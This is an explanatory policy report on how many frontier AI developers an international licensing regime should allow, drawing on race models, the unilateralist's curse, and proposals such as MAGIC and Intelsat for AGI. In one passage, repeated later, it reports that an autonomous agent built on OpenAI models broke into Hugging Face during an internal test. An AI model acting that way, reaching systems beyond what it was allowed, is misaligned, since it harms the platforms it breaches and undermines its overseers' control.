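# How many frontier AI developers an international licensing regime should permit

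## What a frontier license is and how many developers there are now

A frontier AI developer is an organization that trains AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. Examples include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). No international rule limits who may become a frontier developer. A licensing regime would forbid frontier development without a license, a permission that the issuing authority could refuse, attach conditions to or revoke. A developer that holds a license is a licensee. States that agreed on such a regime would have to decide whether to limit the number of licensees and, if so, how many to allow.

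Having few licensees makes verification (checking that licensees obey the rules and that nobody develops without a license) easier, because inspectors can watch two developers more closely than twenty. A small group may also be less prone to racing, which means cutting safety work or time to stay ahead of rivals. But a small group leaves advanced AI in the hands of a few people or states, and at some point nobody outside can restrain them, a condition known as power concentration. A government order or a fault at a shared supplier can also disable several licensees at once (a common-cause failure), and if there are only a few, that may mean all of them.

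### What a license would permit, and who would issue it

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divided frontier AI development into three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it to users. A regulator could grant one license before work starts, with conditions that apply through release, or issue a separate license for each stage. Smith illustrated separate licenses with the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as it then stood. Microsoft would need a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to release it. The regulator could also license only deployment and examine at that point how safely the developer had trained the model.

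Licensing deployment alone does not cover every risk, because a thief can steal a model from a poorly secured data center before anyone applies to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A license that applied only at release would not have covered that test. For a treaty about the number of developers, training is probably the most important stage to license, since a company with a finished model has the capability whether or not it may sell access.

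Smith's proposed conditions include security against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring once the model is in use. The tests are the weak part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. In November 2026 AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A license issued today would therefore show that a developer had met the conditions, but would not fully establish that the model was safe.

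Smith considered three possible issuers of the license within the U.S. government: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a more recent American plan, the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Jayapal has not introduced as a bill. Under it, Congress would approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would need further approval before release.

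A treaty could have national authorities issue licenses under common rules, or give that job to an international body. Scholefield and colleagues recommend something in between, an international network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development when risks are unacceptable. The choice affects the number of licensed developers, because if each state licenses its own and the treaty sets no total, the number is the sum of the licenses each state decides to issue.

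Several bills before the U.S. Congress in late 2026 stop short of licensing because they would let a developer proceed unless the regulator intervened, whereas a licensing regime would make it wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill sets a higher bar for intervention. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

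Voluntary testing is weaker than either, since a developer can decline it. The Trump administration set up voluntary pre-deployment reviews by executive order in 2026. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, described them that June in the magazine Persuasion.

### What counts as one developer

Companies are the obvious unit to count, but organizations under common control have to count as one developer, or a corporate group could collect licenses through its subsidiaries. Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind are therefore a single developer. Partnerships are harder to classify because a cloud company may own the data center in which another company trains its model. Jayapal's framework would forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework does not define "AI company".

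A license could also attach to a project, so a joint laboratory run by several states would be a single licensee with many owners. Or it could attach to a training run, as in most treaty proposals. These set a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, and would regulate every run above it. Scholefield and colleagues found a ten-thousandfold range of thresholds, from 10²¹ FLOP in a proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ FLOP in one by the campaign group PauseAI. More organizations need permission under a lower threshold, so by choosing one, negotiators would settle much of the question of how many developers to permit before they discussed a maximum. They would also have to keep revising the threshold, because better algorithms need less computing to reach the same capability.

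*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, reports that four companies had released 44 major models that year by 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. These companies would need four licenses if a regime licensed developers, and 44 if it licensed each model.

Several licensees can also answer to the same state. OpenAI and Anthropic would be two licensees, but both answer to the U.S. government, and in 2026 a single export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos models. Ten licensees in one country would compete for customers but do much less to spread political control.

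### From none to no limit

A treaty could prohibit all frontier development until developers can show that their systems are safe. It could permit one developer, usually a joint international laboratory. It could permit a small fixed number, either through a cap (a maximum number of licensees set in the treaty or its rules) or through a closed list, which names the permitted parties or identifies them by some past date or fact. It could allow a certain number per state, so that the total grows as more states join. Or it could rely on entry criteria, conditions that any applicant may meet, with no limit on how many do.

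A licensing regime without a cap could still leave few developers. Smith warned that excessive regulatory burdens could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. A developer that cannot afford to comply is excluded just as it would be if a cap had been reached.

States also don't have to permit the same number of developers at every level of capability. In a treaty draft by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues review, a joint laboratory would develop models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody would develop models above that range.

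In Persuasion, Miotti argued that no developer should be allowed to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. He says developers grow their systems out of data and do not understand the result. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside a model. Research on controlling such systems lags far behind their capabilities, and even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from building superintelligence without the solution. If all this is right, no license condition can make the work safe, and cutting the number of licensees from ten to two would not prevent an accident. Miotti also thinks states could enforce a ban, because TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography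 machines for them, and satellites can see the data centers.

A prohibition would make inspections easier, because inspectors would not have to tell licensed training runs from unlicensed ones above the threshold. But the states whose companies lead would have to give up the most. Miotti concedes that the US government has little appetite for international cooperation, and that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The monitoring problem would hurt any licensing regime, so it counts against prohibition in particular only if evasion is more tempting when nobody holds a license. That seems plausible, though Miotti replies that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces.

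A ban on superintelligence is narrower than a ban on everything at today's frontier, so states would still have to decide who may work just below the banned level. Some prohibitions are also temporary, and when one ends, somebody has to decide how many developers may resume work. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring.

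### The count in late 2026

The number of organizations near the frontier depends on the measure and the cutoff. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines results on coding, science, knowledge work and general reasoning into one index. In its 27 October edition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the website Arena, users compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's rankings for 23–29 November.

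| Measure | Where the line falls | Companies inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, October index | Within 3 points of the top | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis, October index | Within 8 points | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Artificial Analysis, October index | Within 12 points | At least four, including Moonshot of China |
| Arena votes, all uses (IT之家) | Ten highest models | Google, Meta, Anthropic |
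| Arena votes, web front ends (IT之家) | Ten highest models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba |

The Arena rankings measure what users like, as IT之家 cautions, so they should carry less weight than the test scores. OpenAI has no model in Arena's overall top ten, although it is one point from the top of the October index. But the votes do help show how many developers there are behind the leaders. In the IT之家 digest of 16 November, seven Chinese companies had models in the top thirty for web front ends: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Xiaomi, Tencent and Z.ai. Two weeks later, the American companies Thinking Machines and SpaceXAI had entries there as well. Together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, that makes at least thirteen companies.

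In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 performed best on that measure among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Roughly, two companies have the top test scores, five appear near the top of at least one ranking (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba), and a dozen or more are close behind. Every company named here is American or Chinese. These figures will soon be out of date, since the four American companies in the Indian tally released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November. If states allowed only two licensees and chose them by October's test scores, both would be American, and China seems unlikely to sign such an agreement.

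### Where governments stand

No international licensing regime for frontier AI exists, and none of the official talks made public by early December 2026 aimed to create one. The largest obstacle is US opposition. On 19 November, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

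Washington and Beijing do talk about AI, on a smaller scale. In late September they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". The incident channel was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and the two governments planned to use the APEC talks to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

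Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A limit on the number of licensees would need far more checking than this agreement.

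Britain is seeking something broader, a "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt at its November 2027 summit. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control, transparency with incident reporting, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit. Licensing is not among them, and Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the plan does not aim to stop development. The British government is putting this effort ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

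A Politico analysis, relayed on 4 December by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, found that few people know what form the compact will take. It suggested that Britain would probably begin with private talks when it takes over the G20 presidency in Miami later that month.

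## A model of a race between several teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) formalized the argument that fewer developers would race less. *Racing to the Precipice* models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety. They calculated how much safety the teams would give up once each had adjusted to the others. The number of teams is one of the variables, so the model gives at least a rough idea of what a cap on licensees might achieve.

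Each of the n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

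A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, and the largest possible gap in capability is μ points. If μ is 2, dropping all precautions makes up half of that gap. If μ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins almost regardless of capability.

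Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory may know its exact budget and staff but still not know its capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is. All the teams then face the same decision, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

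Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. Its score goes up by ε, and its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. (This is true for any number of teams. In a larger field the team has more rivals it might just overtake, but is less likely to beat all the others as well, and the two effects cancel.) If the team wins when a rival would otherwise have won, its expected payoff is s instead of s(1 − e), a difference of se. The shortcut is therefore worth ε × se/μ. It also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

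se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which equals 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. If μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 0 for two teams, 50% for four and 75% for eight. The risk rises because a team in a crowded race expects to lose, so its own carelessness will probably never matter, while a shortcut helps it as much as it would in a smaller race.

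The number of teams and their enmity appear in the formula only as a product. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 therefore take the same precautions as two teams with an enmity of 1, and a treaty that halved the enmity between licensees could permit twice as many of them at the same risk. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. To reduce the number of teams, they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

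### When teams know their own or each other's capabilities

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

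With more teams, the leader has a smaller lead on average and so less room for precautions. The best of n teams is on average μ/(n + 1) ahead of the next, so with μ = 2 the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.22 with eight.

In the intermediate case, a team knows its own capability but not the others'. It then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. The table shows the risk of disaster in all three cases with μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

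| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if μ is 6.

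This happens because only weak teams cut corners when capabilities are private. With an enmity of 0.5, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5 when there are two teams, or at least 3 when there are five. When μ is 1, no team reaches either threshold, so they all cut corners, and each cuts more in a race of five than in a race of two. When μ is 6, many teams reach the threshold, and a disaster can happen only if every team falls below it. The chance of that is about 6% with two teams and about 3% with five. Even then, the best of five teams tends to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, and so takes more care.

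This exception is a poor basis for setting a cap because it applies only when teams differ widely in capability and know little about each other. Anthropic and OpenAI keep some models private, but their test scores are nearly equal, so their situation seems closer to the last column of the table, with a small lead.

### The lone team, and the effect of inspection

The model cannot show that a single developer would be safe, because it assumes this. A team without rivals gains nothing from a shortcut, so it chooses s = 1, and at s = 1 disasters never happen. But real developers make mistakes even without competitive pressure. They can misjudge a test, miss a flaw in their training method or fail to secure a data center. A monopolist might not have run the OpenAI test behind the Hugging Face break-in any better. A fair comparison between one licensee and several would have to add these errors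 to every row, and the model provides no way to estimate them.

The model also assumes that safety always makes a team lose ground. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for this, since a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that customers or governments reward the safer developer.

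Inspectors find out how capable each licensee's systems are. If they publish their findings, the teams move from the first column of the table to the last, which raises the risk from 75% to 78% for eight teams and from 0 to 42% for two. This is awkward for a licensing regime, because publication does the most harm when there are few licensees, and ease of inspection is one of the main reasons for wanting few.

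There is good reason to doubt that this would happen in practice. Inspectors can withhold what they learn about one licensee from the others. The result also depends on two strong assumptions, that the slightest lead guarantees winning the race and that the winner's system is the only source of danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) points out both assumptions and presents a two-team model in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. Teams that learn they are close together still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart cut fewer. Public information was more dangerous than private information only when small leads were very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it was often safer.

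Emery and colleagues also modelled a race in which the loser's system could cause harm. They found that the race became more dangerous the more safety depended on the loser's precautions. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and each team also relies on the other to be careful.

Teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues choose once and never see how rivals respond, whereas licensees would watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. Openness about internal capabilities therefore makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. A licensing regime is closer to this setting than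 to a single blind choice, so the warning about inspection probably deserves little weight.

### If the regulator could enforce a minimum

Licensing would also change the model in a more basic way, because a license comes with conditions. Suppose the regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9. The winner's AI would then have at most a 10% chance of causing a disaster, whether there were two teams, eight or fifty, so a cap on their number would add little. Within this model, the case for limiting the number of licensees depends on the regulator being unable to enforce the conditions fully.

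Enforcement does get harder as the number of teams grows, both because inspectors have more places to visit and because each team loses less by cheating. With μ = 2 and e = 1 again, suppose nobody knows who is ahead and every team is at the required safety level of 0.9. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε gains 0.45ε. With two teams it also loses 0.5ε, so neither wants to cheat and the rule needs little or no enforcement. With eight teams it loses only 0.125ε, less than a third of the gain. A regulator of eight licensees would have to make up that difference with inspections and penalties.

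A regulator also cannot enforce s directly, because s is the probability that a finished system is safe, and current evaluations cannot establish that. It can instead require things it can observe, such as tests, staff or computing power for safety research, but developers can offset these requirements by changing other behavior. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs that must raise the share of their computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%. The risk of catastrophe in the model falls only from 75% to 54%, because the labs use part of the extra safety to go faster. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk is 4%.

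### More developers, more chances of an accident

A separate argument for having few developers doesn't depend on rivalry at all. Say that each developer has a probability p of building a system that causes a catastrophe, and that what happens at one developer has no bearing on the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the risk is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 40% with ten. The risk grows with the number of developers even if all of them are careful and on friendly terms.

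The formula holds only if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe. If the other developers' sound systems could detect or contain the bad one, more developers would bring some protection as well as more risk. The formula also assumes that p doesn't change with n. Five developers that each carry a 1% risk are together about as safe as one that carries 5%, so a regime that admitted only careful applicants might be as safe as a regime that admitted a single average applicant.

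The number of developers may also be the wrong thing to limit, since the danger may come from each new training run or release. If each of the 44 models in the Indian newspaper's tally carried a risk of 0.5%, the combined risk would be about 20%, whether four companies made them or one. A cap on licensees would help only if the remaining developers trained fewer models in total. That might well happen, because rivals duplicate a lot of work, but a treaty could instead limit training runs directly.

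The assumption that matters most is that each developer's risk is independent of the others'. Frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar models on similar chips. If the main danger is an undetected flaw in a common training method, either all of them have it or none do, and at p = 5% the total risk stays at 5% whether there is one developer or ten. The risks from theft, sabotage and bad management are more independent across companies. The total risk for ten developers with p = 5% is therefore somewhere between 5% and 40%, and nobody has the data to say where in that range it falls.

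The risk of a mistaken release also grows with the number of developers. Suppose several well-meaning developers each have a version of a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance of a release is 10% with one developer and 41% with five, if they err independently, because the most optimistic developer's judgment determines whether the system is released. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

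Changing who decides works better here than reducing the number of developers. If a majority of the five had to agree to a release, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of a mistaken release would drop below 1%. A single licensing authority that must approve each release also takes the decision away from the most optimistic developer. But if every state has its own authority and a license from any one of them is enough, the curse returns, because the most lenient state then decides instead of the most optimistic developer.

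### Later models

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version of their report, says that its results would be a guide to policy only if they persisted in more realistic models. Economists have since built several such models, which don't all give the same result about the number of competitors.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school,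 that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this logic further. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, and that harm cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting. This is also true with more than two players. If that is right, reducing ten licensees to three would not make any of them give more weight to the size of the catastrophe when deciding whether to race.

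Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't recommend simply cutting the firms' resources, because when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety by letting each one pursue both speed and precautions. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A treaty that capped licensees and also cut their computing power could therefore undo part of its own benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, as its caution might lead private firms to slow down.

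*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier about how the number of developers affects risk. In its model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the competition for a prize, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, which is the same for everyone, all the players die. A single player is still safest, but the risk is highest with two players and falls with each one added after that. If the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and the contest strongly favors the strongest player, the paper's formula gives a risk of 42% for two players, 32% for five and 21% for ten.

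In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team's shortcuts harm nobody, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's, the most reckless player endangers everyone even if it loses, so a team still has reason to be careful when it has many rivals. More rivals also reduce the benefit of a shortcut, because a slight edge is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

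His result holds only if no player wants the prize more than it fears the catastrophe, and if the players settle on the safest of several possible equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which everybody drops all restraint. These conditions would be hard for ten competing companies to meet. The shared threshold is also the extreme case of dependence between developers, in which a second developer that is no more reckless than the first adds no danger of its own.

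Gan's model shows how much this last assumption matters. In it, labs choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and finishing earlier makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan first assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, and divides it among them, so each lab feels less responsible as more join. The risk of catastrophe is then 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

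He also tries the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed danger of its own. The incentive to race then weakens beyond three labs, much as in Polborn's model, and each lab may slow down. Total risk still rises with the number of labs, up to five, because more of them can go wrong. So a treaty's negotiators would need to know whether the danger comes mostly from flaws that all developers share or from each developer's own faults, as they would with the independent draws.

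All these models assume that players calculate their best move, but people may not race that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player game, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe option. The effect could be stronger in a race between eight teams, where up to seven are behind at any time, but a two-player experiment can't show that. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version of such a game for any number of companies, with language models as players. The language models chose more extreme policies than people do, so they are a poor substitute for volunteers.

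Gan's percentages are illustrative. He took the 75% risk for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the contest until three labs would choose a pace that carried that risk. The differences between policies are more useful than the percentages themselves. Removing one of the three labs lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. Keeping all three and setting one research pace for them lowers it to 6%, but they then take 69 months to make the progress they would otherwise make in 18. If the shared pace may delay them by no more than a year, the risk is 47%, only slightly lower than with two labs and no rule about pace.

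## Proposals for a single developer: MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn, a single developer carries the least risk because it has nobody to race. The models don't cover how states could keep everyone else from developing frontier AI or restrain an organization without rivals. Several writers have tried to design a project that deals with both problems.

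### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban training runs outside the laboratory that exceed a compute limit. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which members would lower over time. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical images, would stay legal.

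Cloud companies would enforce most of the ban, since they already track how much computing their customers use. Over time, members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. Inspectors would have had few organizations to monitor, at least in 2023.

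The ban does more than the laboratory to prevent a race. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that proposes MAGIC, among other measures, pairs MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing, so that the laboratory can study powerful systems without having to stay ahead of competitors. MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the best of that time, and try to build equally capable ones that researchers could understand and keep within known bounds. It would move on to stronger systems only after proving these safe. If it couldn't, it would stop building and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

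That could be a long wait, because AISI doesn't think current evaluations can certify any system as safe. By 2026 Miotti was arguing that nobody should build superintelligence, and MAGIC might come close to that result if it followed its own rule.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security and control harder. So even this strict proposal could allow several laboratories, as long as one authority decides what anyone may train.

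Hausenloy and colleagues say little about how that authority would work. They set aside political feasibility and give no voting rules. They want every country to be able to join and share the benefits, but don't specify who would decide whether a system was safe, or what members could do if the laboratory's managers or host country took control of the laboratory.

### A project with an American majority

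Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific about control. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The author presents the note as work in progress and says its details are probably wrong. The plan is called Intelsat for AGI, after the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave members votes in proportion to their investment.

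Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four that chipmaking depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its founding membership might deter China from joining.

Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. A non-member that also stopped training them would receive cheap access to the project's models, a small share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with any country that continued.

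The project would be the only licensee, but it would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. Its monopoly would also be looser than MAGIC's. Under the draft treaty, a member could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research.

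The author expects the main benefit of a monopoly to be time. Once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress could become extremely fast (an intelligence explosion), and a developer without close rivals could pause for a few months to test its systems. It could delay the uses with the most military value and ban the most dangerous ones. It would also find it easier to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

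To get this time, the project would first have to get far ahead of everyone else by paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought's author would gladly accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for the ability to stop and start. MAGIC would do nearly the opposite, holding everyone back until someone had proof of safety. The Intelsat plan seems riskier in this respect because it would certainly speed up development, while the pause would depend on governments agreeing to stop just after spending what could be a trillion dollars or more on a single run.

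### Who could outvote the United States

The United States would own 52% of the project and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no vote, so the US could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

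The US could meet the two-thirds threshold for a major decision alone if the 23% were unsold or held entirely by companies, and only the other shares counted. It would then have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The founders' consent is a better check, since the US would have to persuade five of the other eight. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix requires only the two-thirds vote.

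The plan also includes physical safeguards in case the US tries to seize the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of six of the nine founders. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data center generally has to decrypt a model to run it, and soldiers could take over the building while the model is decrypted.

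An American majority makes the plan unfair to most of the world, as its author says, but the US would be unlikely to join without one. In return for giving up some control, the US would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and get first claim on advanced chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the US went ahead alone. The author concedes that many such threats seem far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they come to believe AGI is close.

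### Merging Western projects and racing China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked a narrower question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They define centralization as merging all Western projects or closing all but the leading one, and they use "Western" to mean mostly American. Their best guess was that centralization would be bad on balance, though they were very unsure.

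A merger would reduce racing between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson suspect the benefit would be modest, partly because teams inside one project can still race each other and because the US government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Their critics doubt that such regulation would come in time or be any good, and Hadshar and Davidson list this among the ways they could be wrong.

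Merging American developers would still leave Chinese competitors. The merger might widen the American lead, because the merged project would have all the American developers' chips, and a country with a longer lead can pause for longer without being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps faster than the US could. It might also try harder to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if American leaders had justified the merger as a way of beating China, they would find it politically hard to stop when they were ahead.

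A merger could fail to reduce the risk. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If five American developers merged, a race of six teams would become a race of two, but if the merger also raised average enmity from 0.3 to 0.9, the risk would stay the same.

The combined project might not be faster either. In a comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Xavier O'Rourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, software and which ideas to pursue, and that a single project would probably make worse decisions than the best of several competing companies. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than speed it up, although she thought a very large increase in computing power could change that.

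Another reader compared AI to nuclear fusion, which had many projects in the 1960s and progressed more slowly after the field centralized. A third replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, in which case centralization didn't cause the slowdown.

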